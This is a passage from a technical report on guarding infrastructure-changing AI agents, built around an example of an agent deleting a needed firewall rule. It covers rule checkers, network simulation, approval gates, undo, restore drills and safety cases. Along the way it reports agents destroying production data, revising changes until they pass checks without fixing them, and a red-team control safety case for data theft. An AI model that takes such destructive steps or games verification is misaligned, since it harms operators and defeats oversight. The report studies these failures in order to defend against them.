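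Suppose two rules specify different actions. If the earlier rule matches every packet that the later rule matches, the later rule never takes effect. If it matches only some of them, the rules conflict on those packets.

The program uses only the rules, so the model's confidence doesn't affect its result. It must compare each new rule with the existing ones, because each command looks valid on its own. It should treat partial overlaps differently from dead rules. Engineers often deliberately allow one server and then deny the rest of its network, so flagging every overlap would raise many false alarms. The program cannot determine which of two contradictory rules the requester wanted, so someone has to ask the requester.

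Ruddell recommends that companies not let such a model execute infrastructure commands on its own without an external verification layer. A rule checker is one such layer, and it can run before the command does. His claim about monitors holds for those that rely on signs of doubt from the model, which a rule checker does not need.

### Computing which traffic gets through

In a network with many routers, each router's routes depend on what its neighbours announce, so no single configuration file determines where traffic goes. The program Batfish reads the configuration files of all the devices and simulates the forwarding decisions they would produce.

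Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, use Batfish to compare two versions of a network. For each destination, their program draws a graph with an arrow from every router to the next one on the route. It then derives four kinds of fact from the graph:

- traffic from a given router reaches the destination
- traffic from a given router does not reach it
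- traffic from a given router always passes through a particular other router
- traffic from a given router is spread over a certain number of paths

Engineers can do the same for the current and proposed configurations. Any fact that holds in one but not the other results from the change.

Small configuration edits can have large effects. Protogeros and colleagues built 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 devices. On average, the faults changed 0.44% of the configuration lines but 6.8% of the facts, and half of the facts in the worst case.

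In the firewall example, the comparison would show that the database server could reach the backup site before the change but not after. A colleague is more likely to recognise the problem from that description than from a rule number. But deleting an unneeded "allow" rule also closes a path, so its report would look the same. A program can block the harmful deletion only if someone has listed the path to the backup site as a requirement.

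The comparison can also prove that some deletions are harmless because another rule already permits the same traffic. An agent restricted to such deletions would not need hit counters, but it would leave many unused rules in place.

Batfish has limits because it simulates devices instead of running their software. Protogeros and colleagues note that network verifiers cover only some protocols and can model complex behaviour inaccurately. Their own comparison assumes that every link is working, so a change that removes the only spare route could pass. If the live firewall's configuration no longer matches its file, the analysis does not describe the actual network.

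### Running the real software

Some errors, such as a reference to a missing file, pass a schema check and appear only when the actual program reads its settings. Many programs have a test mode for finding such errors. The web server nginx, for instance, can read a new configuration and check that it can open the files named there, without putting the configuration into use.

A test mode can still miss settings that the program uses only later. Tianyin Xu and colleagues found that many server programs do not check their fault-handling settings at startup, so they built a tool that generates code to imitate the later use of a setting while avoiding side effects. The tool detected more than 75% of the real latent errors in their evaluation. It could not have caught the missing transfer rule, because a firewall configuration without that rule is still valid.

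Engineers can also apply the whole change to a copy of the environment. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in emulated networks that run real router software on virtual devices.

In one run, an agent had to steer traffic for several destinations. It told a router to make one of its connections less attractive for the first destination, then entered a similar instruction for another destination on the same connection. The router accepted both commands without an error, but the second replaced the first. The agent discovered this by checking the resulting routes and reading the configuration back. On a live network, an agent that relied on the lack of errors would have left traffic on the wrong path.

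A trial catches only the errors that somebody tests for. Liu and colleagues check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them, so a configuration can pass every test and still break a connection that the task did not mention. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) adds that simulation takes a lot of computing power and gives weaker guarantees than static verification, which analyses the configuration without running it. Emulation's advantage is that it doesn't depend on a simplified model of each router.

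A copy of the firewall would have stayed healthy after the deletion, just as the original did. An engineer could have found the problem only by including a backup site in the copy and running the monthly job there.

### Human approval

A person may remember something that is not recorded in any file, such as the monthly transfer. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a gate that by default sends every irreversible call to a person and executes reversible ones without asking. Deleting the rule is easy to undo, so this gate, like any that stops only calls that are hard to undo, would probably allow the deletion without consulting anyone who might remember the transfer.

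When prompts become more frequent, people stop reading the routine ones carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers answering a coding agent's permission prompts let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Engineers who review a dry run are doing a different task, so they may do better or worse.

A reviewer's ability to catch an error also depends on the information they receive. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, proposes that every change pass a gate based on the action, the evidence for it, the company's policy and a list of conditions that must stay true. The survey also warns that corrupted logs or measurements can mislead an agent. A reviewer who received the firewall's hit counter with the request could have noticed that the counter covered only ten days.

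### When the system changes after the dry run

A dry run describes the system at one moment, and hours or days may pass before someone applies the change. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a service with three servers that needs two of them running. Two agents each get approval to take a different server offline. Both approvals are reasonable while all three servers are running, but carrying out both changes leaves only one running.

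Other errors can occur between approval and execution. An agent with approval to change a test server might try to use that approval on a production database. Two tasks might use one approval at the same time. Or a response might get lost, so the agent repeats a change that already worked.

He and Yu's system, KedgeFlow, issues a signed approval for one exact request and lets the agent use it only once. If the response is lost, the approval still counts as used, so the agent cannot retry with the same approval.

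The approval can also include a condition on the state of the target, such as a version number. If the firewall's rules were at version 41 during the dry run and someone has since edited them to version 42, the firewall rejects the change and the agent has to do a new dry run. The firewall must check the version and apply the change as a single step, or the rules could be edited between the two. The DynamoDB outage happened because a program did these separately. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but ran so slowly that the plan was outdated by the time it was applied.

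Version numbers do not solve the problem of the three servers, because removing one server does not change another's version. The service itself would have to count its running servers at the moment it removes one.

In a test of the single-use rule, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 approvals produced exactly one success per approval. The test ran on one computer, and related tests used a simulated target, so they do not show how the system would behave with a real cloud provider. When He and Yu gave KedgeFlow a deliberately permissive policy, it authorised an undesirable change. Binding an approval to an exact request ensures that the agent carries out what somebody approved, even if the approval was a mistake. The transfer rule was the same before and after its dry run, so a version check would have let the deletion through.

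### Do agents do better with a verifier?

In several experiments, the model received the results of a check and could try again. The success rates below are for the same model with and without these retries.

| Test | Model | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing Terraform files (Chauhan) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 92% |
| Repairing Terraform files (Chauhan) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 68% |
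| Repairing Terraform files (Chauhan) | Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 70% |
| Writing Terraform files (Jouini) | GPT-4o with documentation | 70% | 84% |

In Chauhan's test, most of the gain came from the first retry. Opus produced 17 successful repairs on its first attempt, 28 on its second and one on its third. The prompt used without retries did not name the fault, but that cannot explain all the failures, because the success rate for Terraform was even lower with another single-attempt prompt that did name it. Chauhan suggests that this second prompt's strict output format partly caused the lower rate, and that naming one resource made the models overlook the same fault elsewhere in the file.

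The improvement is real but easy to overstate, because the same program gave the feedback and scored the result. An agent can satisfy the program's checks and still break the infrastructure. Chauhan's scanner looks for known security faults and does not test whether customers can still reach the server.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a more useful measure for a gate, the share of admitted actions that fail silently. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain errors that the checks detect and 10 contain errors that they don't. If the gate blocks the 100, it admits 900 changes, and 10 of them (1.1%) are wrong. If the agent instead revises the 100 until they pass, but 20 of the revisions satisfy the checks without fixing the problem, the gate admits all 1,000 changes, and 30 of them (3%) are wrong. The agent completes more work, but the share of silent failures almost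 triples.

Results on network tasks vary widely. Protogeros and colleagues gave nine models the configurations of broken networks and a list of symptoms, with no verifier to consult. The best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else. The researchers also measured a regression rate, which is the number of requirements the repair broke divided by the number that were broken at the start or that the repair broke. If 10 requirements were broken and a model fixed eight but broke two others, its regression rate would be 2 out of 12, or 17%. The average rate was 8.6% for GPT-5.2 and about 3.5% for Claude 4.5 Opus, which repaired less. Models often fixed some of the faults and missed the rest. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that repairs need a verifier in the loop, but they did not test one.

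Liu and colleagues let agents run diagnostic commands while they worked, and tested eight combinations of model and reasoning mode on 480 tasks each. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning, satisfied 96.1% of the test cases on average but passed every test in only 85.2% of tasks. In many of the other tasks, the network therefore did most of what the operator wanted, and a quick inspection could have missed the failures.

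Some agents also changed details that the task had specified. One replaced the given network addresses with its own scheme, which was consistent but wrong. A program could catch this before the change is applied by comparing the addresses in the request with those in the proposed configuration.

Comparing a configuration with a reference text is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Two of the eight combinations had text-similarity scores of 0.68 and 0.69, but one passed 23% of the tasks and the other 74%. *NetAgentBench* (2026) likewise argues that text matching cannot capture how a network changes as an agent works on it.

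Agents can also help with drift. NSync, an agent built by Yang and colleagues, reads the cloud provider's log of changes and updates the Terraform files to match. On 372 cases of drift, its first attempt was right 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a general-purpose Claude agent. If an update is wrong, the next "apply" could undo a live change that somebody needed.

Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests.

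### Where the signal lies

The table sorts configuration errors by where someone could find evidence of them. The deleted transfer rule is the example of a side effect.

| Error | Example | Where the signal lies | Check that can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | A missing bracket | The proposed change | Syntax check |
| Contradiction | A "deny" rule that cancels an "allow" rule | The proposed change, sometimes combined with existing rules | Rule checker |
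| Breach of a written rule | A plan that destroys a database | The proposed change, as the dry run lists it | Policy as code |
| Wrong target or environment | A production database used as scratch space | The live state, which shows what the target is for | Lookup of the target just before the call |
| Valid change with an unwanted side effect | Deleting the transfer rule stops the monthly copy | The live state if it records the dependency, otherwise only later effects | Network verification or a trial, if someone has listed what must keep working |
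| Omitted change | An agent updates two of three routers | The live state after a trial, compared with the request | Tests of the required result, in a simulation or a copy |
| Valid change that serves a misunderstood purpose | An agent removes test servers that the requester meant to keep | Only the requester's intention | A question to the requester |

The transfer rule also involves a misunderstanding of the word "unused". If the agent had asked about it, the engineer might have insisted on a longer record, but Ji and colleagues found that agents tend to guess instead of asking.

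A company can turn some side effects into breaches of a written rule by recording what must keep working. For example, a rule that the database server must be able to reach the backup site would let a program block the deletion in March. Somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, most likely the person who set up the transfer.

Without that line or a question to the right colleague, deleting the rule passes every automatic check that uses only information available in March. The error could still be caught on 10 May, when the cleanup task runs. If the task did a dry run first, its list of planned deletions would include the 1 April snapshot, and a rule could block that deletion because the backup site has no copy.

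## What limits the damage when no monitor can see the failure?

If a monitor can't recognise a failure when it happens, engineers can make the failure harmless, keep a way to undo it, or run a test that would reveal it. For example, a check on 10 May preserves the 1 April snapshot even if nobody knows that the firewall rule is gone. How well each measure works depends largely on how long the failure can stay hidden.

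### Delayed deletion

A delayed deletion makes data unavailable at once but destroys it only after a set time. This helps when an agent deletes the wrong thing and someone notices before the delay ends. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been more than enough for PocketOS, whose founder was dealing with the deletion within minutes. Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups, according to Abdelwahab.

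The delay has to be longer than the time a loss can go unnoticed. If a company checks its data every seven days and needs one day to react, it needs a delay of at least eight days, because the deletion may come just after a check. In the firewall example, a 48-hour delay would postpone the destruction of the 1 April snapshot from 10 May to 12 May, and nobody would look for the snapshot in those two days.

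### Isolated backups and scoped credentials

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Two copies under one credential can fail from the same cause, as at PocketOS, where, according to Jacobs, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data. In the firewall example, the agent has no access to the backup site, so the copies already there are safe, but separate credentials don't help when new copies fail to arrive.

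Limiting a credential to one environment protects against an agent changing the production system while believing it is working on a test system. Railway's customers can restrict a token to one environment of one project. With a token for staging only, the PocketOS agent's call would have produced an error instead of a deletion, without a monitor having to judge whether the call was sensible.

Isolation inside the infrastructure also limits damage. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot, agents configured a network that several tenants shared. Giving the agents a more abstract interface improved their success rate but did not change how often they harmed other tenants. The network itself limited the damage by keeping each tenant's routes in a separate table.

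Neither kind of limit prevents a mistake within the agent's own job. An agent that removes firewall rules needs permission to remove them.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small part of a system, wait, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how much of the system a bad change can reach, as long as its effects appear during the wait.

A staged rollout did not reveal the fault behind Google's outage of 12 June 2025. According to the company's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, Google had released new code for checking quotas and policies region by region. The faulty part ran only if a certain kind of policy change triggered it, and no such change arrived during the rollout. When one did arrive, with some fields left blank, a database copied it around the world within seconds, rather than in stages like the code, and the program crashed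 in every region.

Google told customers that a feature flag would have caught the error in staging, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. A feature flag is a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time. The flag would have helped only if someone had also tried the new kind of policy while the code was on for those projects.

Suppose a company wants agents to remove unused firewall rules at fifty sites and starts with one. If the trial lasts a week in March and the first site shows no problems, the agents proceed to the other forty-nine, and all fifty snapshot transfers fail on 1 April. If the trial lasts until someone has confirmed that the April snapshot arrived, only one site is affected. The trial has to last until the least frequent routine affected by the change has run, which is hard to arrange when nobody remembers that routine.

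### Changes that revert unless someone confirms them

Network engineers have long risked cutting off their own access to a router when they change its configuration. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the usual protection, the confirmed commit. The router applies the new configuration but restores the old one if no confirmation arrives within a set time, 600 seconds by default. The NETCONF standard, as quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), requires this reversal on any device that offers the feature.

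A confirmed commit rolls a change back unless confirmation arrives in time, so it works even when the change has destroyed the only channel that could carry an error message. An ordinary change is assumed to have succeeded if no error arrives.

The router also undoes a good change if the engineer forgets to confirm it. One contributor to NANOG's *junos config commit question*, a thread on a mailing list for network operators, sets the router's deadline to five minutes and an egg timer to three as a reminder. Juniper's *confirmed commit from platform* instead describes management software that applies a change with a deadline, runs a check on the device, and confirms the change only if the check passes.

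Whether that check would catch the deleted transfer rule depends on what it covers. A program that relied on the usual health checks would confirm the deletion.

The company could set a longer deadline, since Juniper's timer accepts up to about 136 years. A 30-day deadline set in mid-March would still be running on 1 April, so the company could wait for the snapshot before confirming the change. But an ordinary commit cancels the pending rollback, so the next unrelated change from the same program could make the deletion permanent.

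### Transactional undo and STRATUS

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or leave no trace. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that repair failures in cloud systems. The system has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing repairs that don't work. Its safety condition, transactional no-regression, requires that no completed repair attempt leave the cloud system worse than the agents found it.

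To make "worse" precise, Chen and colleagues give each state s a severity:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × service-level violations + w₃ × lost capacity

The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. If every weight is 1, a system with three alerts, one violation and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 6.

Each repair attempt then follows the same steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
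2. It runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything.
3. It measures the severity again and keeps the changes if the severity is no higher than before.
4. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, the latest one first.

Severity may rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and the changes are kept because severity ends lower than it started. In another, an upgrade with a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. Since every attempt ends at or below its starting severity, no sequence of attempts can end above the severity at which it began. But Chen and colleagues' proof covers only the states between attempts, and customers would still experience the period at 30.

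The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore refuses any command without a matching undo, or replaces it with a command that has one. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Undoing failed attempts made a large difference in tests on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of emulated cloud failures. All three versions used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models.

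| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Without undo, each new attempt started from whatever the previous one had left behind, and retrying that way solved only one more problem. The best competing agent with GPT-4o solved 6 of the 13. STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems from a second benchmark, ITBench, but that result is weaker evidence because some of the faults were unrealistically easy to clear. Chen and colleagues found that in eight ITBench problems the injected fault disappeared when the affected program restarted, whereas a wrong setting in a real system would remain. STRATUS could therefore succeed by restarting programs one after another.

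A severity score built from alerts works for these problems because they all begin with a visible failure, but it would not detect the deleted firewall rule. Severity is 0 both before and after the deletion, so the no-regression condition would hold, STRATUS would keep the change, and the company would lose its backups. If the score also counted a failed test transfer to the backup site, severity would immediately rise to 1 and the undo agent would restore the rule.

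Undo also works only for a limited time. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool first saves what it would need to reverse its action, such as a copy of a database it is about to drop. The system deletes the saved material when the agent's session commits, so it cannot undo an error found three weeks later.

STRATUS blocks an action when the tool has no undo. The system described in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead assumes that such a tool has no side effects, so a recovery could finish and leave a harmful change in place. Blocking by default is safer for silent failures, though it also prevents some useful work.

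### When undo fails

An agent's message cannot be undone once an outsider has read it. CoAgent classes external emails and payments as unrecoverable and holds them until every agent ahead in the queue has finished. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that treats any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data in the same session, unless the destination is on an approved list. On recorded runs, the gate would have paused the relevant action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a specific call. A simpler gate that paused every write call would have done so in 18.

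The stricter gate required only nine more approvals than the original 1,895 across 1,209 harmless runs. But all 11 extra catches came from treating fetching a web page as a way for data to leak out.

Restoring the old state can also destroy work done in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on a colleague's behalf, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A merge that compared the versions kept the colleague's work in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs, and made no change in the four where they were on the same line.

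Their database test had a similar result. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and dropping the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had at the start, so the recovery would have passed a comparison with the original state. Likewise, a company that discovered the missing transfer rule in May should restore only that rule, because loading the whole rule list from March would erase every change since.

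An agent also has to know what it has done before it can repair anything. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which a server carries out a request but its reply gets lost. Without this fault, two small open models completed 83.5% of runs, but with it they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. When the software repeated the call, it duplicated the effect in 53% of runs, which for a payment means charging the customer twice.

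The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In the three workflows whose servers checked these keys, no duplicates occurred and every recovery succeeded. Many of the other servers ignored the keys, which then had no effect. An agent-side log barely helped because it could not show whether the server had acted. Commercial models also succeeded less often at recovery than at undisturbed tasks.

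Rolling back an agent's actions is usually fast, but coordinating the rollback across agents is harder. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of about 4 milliseconds for reversing an agent's file changes in 15 scripted failures. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the area where current production software falls furthest short of its design, and notes that reversing one agent's actions may require changes to another's. STRATUS avoids this problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time. According to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), most evidence for such methods comes from code repositories and test systems.

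### Restore drills

All these recovery methods depend on a working copy or undo command, and a company can find out whether it works only by using it. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to empty the data directory of a standby database server but emptied the primary one instead. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that when staff looked for the daily backups, the storage bucket was empty.

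The backup program was too old for the database and had stopped with an error. The scheduler had sent error emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take six hours earlier for other work, and lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

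GitLab now restores its main databases every day into a new server and runs queries on the result. Every hour, it also restores a randomly chosen disk of code repositories and checks it for recent commits.

Checking for recent data is essential in the firewall example too. If a weekly test restored the newest snapshot at the backup site and checked only that the database opened, it would pass every week, because the 1 March snapshot is intact. The table compares this test with better ones, assuming the agent deletes the transfer rule on 15 March.

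| Test | When it reveals the problem | Snapshots lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly restore of the newest copy, ignoring its date | Never | One more each month from 10 May |
| Quarterly comparison of the backup site with the list of snapshots | 30 June | Two |
| Weekly restore of the newest copy, checking its date | By 8 April | None |
| Weekly transfer of a small test database, restored at the backup site | By 22 March | None |

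The last test uses the path itself instead of waiting for the monthly job, so it finds the fault before the first real transfer fails. A broken path stays hidden for a week at most and three and a half days on average, compared with an average of six months under a yearly test. With the earlier guess of 0.2 breaks a year, the proof-test formula gives a 0.2% chance that the path is broken at any given moment and nobody knows, down from 10% with the yearly test.

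A weekly transfer might even have prevented the mistake. Its traffic would match the transfer rule, so the ten-day hit counter would never read zero and the agent would have had no reason to call the rule unused. But the same traffic can make a rule look needed long after its real purpose has ended.

### Breaking something on purpose

Fault injection can test an alarm the way a restore drill tests a backup. An engineer could block the path to the backup site for an hour and see whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it. This test would have exposed GitLab's rejected emails, just as deliberate breakage exposed the 67 empty checks in Wu's system. If the engineer blocks the path with a confirmed commit and never confirms it, the router will undo the change and end the test automatically.

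Engineers should test automatic rollback on healthy changes as well as faulty ones. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* gives a hypothetical example with 40 trials of a change to a firewall's access list, 20 of which contain an injected fault. If rollback starts in 18 of the faulty trials and 2 of the healthy ones, it catches 90% of the faults and reverses 10% of the good changes. Engineers couldn't work out either rate from the overall rollback rate of 50%. With only 20 faulty trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure runs from about 68% to 99%.

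Recovery needs to be tested across the whole system. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance for companies that run agents, warns that teams often build recovery into each component but never test the components together, so they discover chains of failures during real incidents. GitLab's quarterly "Game Days", which simulate a disaster and measure how long recovery takes, are meant to find such problems earlier. But a team that had forgotten the monthly transfer would not think to block it during a Game Day.

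### Approval by habit

Many companies rely on a person to approve risky actions, but this protection weakens with use. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that the protection has weakened.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so engineers on a live system may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default.

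Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 43% of active command-line users have a standing rule that in practice lets the agent run almost anything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

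The same habit can defeat a confirmed commit. If an engineer confirms every change as soon as the router responds, the rollback timer works but gives almost no protection against a silent failure.

People seem to read more carefully when an agent asks for approval less often and for larger pieces of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste or design, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in the plans, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often people would notice a dangerous step. For the firewall task, a plan would at least give the engineer one list of rules to read instead of fifty prompts.

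## What would a safety case for an infrastructure agent have to show?

Before a company lets an agent change its firewalls unattended, someone has to decide whether the gates, delays, backups and rollbacks are good enough together. In other high-risk industries, operators make that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

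### Claims, evidence and doubts

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a safety case starts with claims about which losses to avoid and how often each would be tolerable. Engineers collect evidence about the system and how it was developed, then write an argument that the evidence supports the claims. Once a claim about one part of the system is supported, it can serve as evidence in the case for the whole system.

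A defeater is a doubt that would invalidate a claim if it were true. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, authors write these doubts into the safety case and either answer them or accept them openly.

Suppose the claim is that a gate catches 99% of harmful deletions, and the evidence is that it caught all 300 faults that engineers planted. One kind of defeater contradicts the claim directly, such as a harmful deletion that got through last month. Another kind accepts the test result but shows that it doesn't support the claim. For example, the planted faults might all involve rules with a description, while the dangerous rules in the live firewall have none. When failures are silent, people rarely find the first kind of defeater, so the safety case's author has to search deliberately for the second.

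### Safety cases for AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped develop several types of argument for safety cases. The simplest is an inability argument, which holds that a model can't do a particular harm even when testers try hard to make it. Goemans and colleagues published a template for this in 2024, using cyberattacks as the example. An inability argument doesn't work for a firewall agent, because the permissions the agent needs for its job also allow it to do harm.

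*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) is closer. It covers the risk that an agent inside an AI company might try to steal data. A red team replaces the agent with a model built to steal data and tests whether the safeguards stop it. The developer then has to argue that the red team tried hard enough, that the safeguards will work as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The last two arguments also apply to unintentional mistakes, but the first applies only in part, because a red team can test the safeguards only against dangers it has thought of.

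The University of York's AMLAS guidance (2021) derives safety requirements for a machine-learning component from the hazards of the whole system. Developers then provide evidence at each stage from data collection to deployment. This method suits a component with a narrow job, such as detecting pedestrians, better than a language model that takes free-text instructions. York's BIG argument (2025) also covers general-purpose models, as part of a case for the whole system that addresses safety alongside other ethical questions.

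Few papers on validating agents focus on whether an agent stays acceptable as its memory, software and surroundings change. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern and found 14 in this category, compared with 105 on behaviour. These counts don't measure the papers' quality. The paper also concludes that existing surveys are not organised around what evidence would justify trusting an agent in deployment.

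### A short case for the firewall agent

All numbers in this example are invented. The company's top claim is that its agents will cause at most two irreversible data losses a year. The agents make 10,000 firewall changes a year, and 10 of those changes would cause such a loss if nothing stopped them.

An average success rate would hide those ten, because an agent that gets everything else right scores 99.9%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging could similarly hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. The paper also reports that, across 15 models, large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, so the company shouldn't assume that the next model will fix the problem. But the paper's safety measure relies on a language model to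 spot violations, and that model could mistake a silent failure for compliance.

The case next has to state what the agent may do. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, call this an operational envelope and give it five parts: permitted actions, subject area, properties that must always hold, outside regulations and degree of autonomy. For the firewall agent, the envelope could read:

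- It may delete "allow" rules at one site at a time, and has no access to snapshots, the backup site or the gate's settings.
- It works only on firewall administration.
- It never deletes a rule without at least a year of traffic records.
- It follows the laws on data retention that apply to the company.
- It acts alone within these limits and asks an engineer when in doubt.

The case must also cover the snapshot cleanup task. The agent never runs that task, but the irreversible step happens there.

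The table groups the ten harmful changes by what could stop them. Covering a wider range of configuration errors would take more rows, but the same questions would apply to each row.

| Class of error | Harmful changes a year | Check | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change made at the wrong site | 2 | Look up the target and compare it with the request | Before the change |
| Closing a path on the list of required paths | 3 | Compare which traffic gets through before and after | Before the change |
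| Closing an unlisted backup path | 3 | Weekly test transfer, and a check for a readable copy | Before the next snapshot deletion |
| Closing an unlisted path that no test uses | 2 | None | Unknown |

The deleted transfer rule belongs in the third row. An example for the fourth is a payroll system that sends its records to an archive every second year and then erases its own copy. A year of traffic records might not include that transfer, and nobody has listed it. Like a designer following IEEE 379, whoever writes the case assumes that these errors will get through.

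### How many losses would remain?

If I is the number of harmful changes that no check can detect, V the number that checks can detect and c the share of those that the checks catch in time, the expected number of losses is:

losses = I + V × (1 − c)

| Version | Calculation | Losses a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks catch 90% | 2 + 8 × 0.10 | 2.8 | 94% |
| Checks catch 99% | 2 + 8 × 0.01 | About 2.1 | 88% |
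| Checks catch 90%, and half of the undetectable errors become reversible | 1 + 8 × 0.10 | 1.8 | 83% |

Only the last version meets the target of two. Cutting the miss rate to a tenth prevents 0.7 losses a year, while making half of the undetectable errors reversible prevents one. The company could make them reversible without knowing which firewall rule was missing, by having programs keep a copy of any data they send until the receiver confirms its arrival.

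The last column assumes that losses happen independently, which they would not if one bad instruction went to many sites.

The 2 is the least supported number here. If the company investigated 300 random changes and found nothing harmful, it could be 95% confident only that there are fewer than about 100 harmful changes a year. Lowering that limit to 2 in 10,000 would take about 15,000 investigations, which is more than the number of changes made in a year.

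The figure is therefore a judgement, and the author should show what happens if it is wrong. If 4 of the 10 harmful changes were undetectable, the last version would leave 2 + 6 × 0.10 = 2.6 losses and miss the target.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose estimating the hidden risk of each action and allowing the action only if the evidence in its favour exceeds that estimate by a margin. They estimate this risk from changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups and suspicious sequences of actions. Deleting the transfer rule may involve none of these, so the estimate could be low even though the action is dangerous. They have not yet tested the method empirically.

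*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review about robots and vehicles by the head of a company called STATE16, offers a more practical idea. It counts an approval as a silent failure if the action was wrong or the evidence was insufficient to approve it. Under that definition, deleting a rule based on a ten-day counter is a failure even if the rule turns out to be dead. Such approvals are much more common than losses, and an auditor can count them without waiting for anyone to need a backup.

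### Evidence for a miss rate

The 90% and 99% in the calculation also need support. The usual method is fault injection, in which engineers plant harmful changes and count how many the gate misses. If the true miss rate is β, the chance of no misses in 300 independent faults is (1 − β)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

β = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

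If a monitor catches all 300 faults in a test, the result supports a claim that it detects at least 99% of faults. A claim of 90% needs only 29 faults without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to faults like those in the test. Littlewood and Rushby require that testers draw cases with the same probabilities as in real operation and have a sound way to judge each result. Under those conditions, they consider testing practical for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. Firewall faults that an engineer invents for a test probably don't meet the first condition.

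Similarity among the faults weakens the evidence further. If the 300 faults are ten small variations on each of 30 ideas, and the gate treats all variations of an idea alike, the test amounts to 30 faults and the limit rises to about 10%. If the 300 faults are independent but divided equally among six classes of error, the limit for any one class is about 6%.

Who plants the faults also matters. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector caught far fewer faults when the person designing them did not know its rules. A company could ask a team that has never worked on the gate to write the tests.

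Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios automatically from a structured description of an industry and its regulations. These scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented user types, but still left more than half untested. The method was not clearly better than prompting a model for scenarios. The researchers also injected 25 faults. Even if all 25 were detected, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence).

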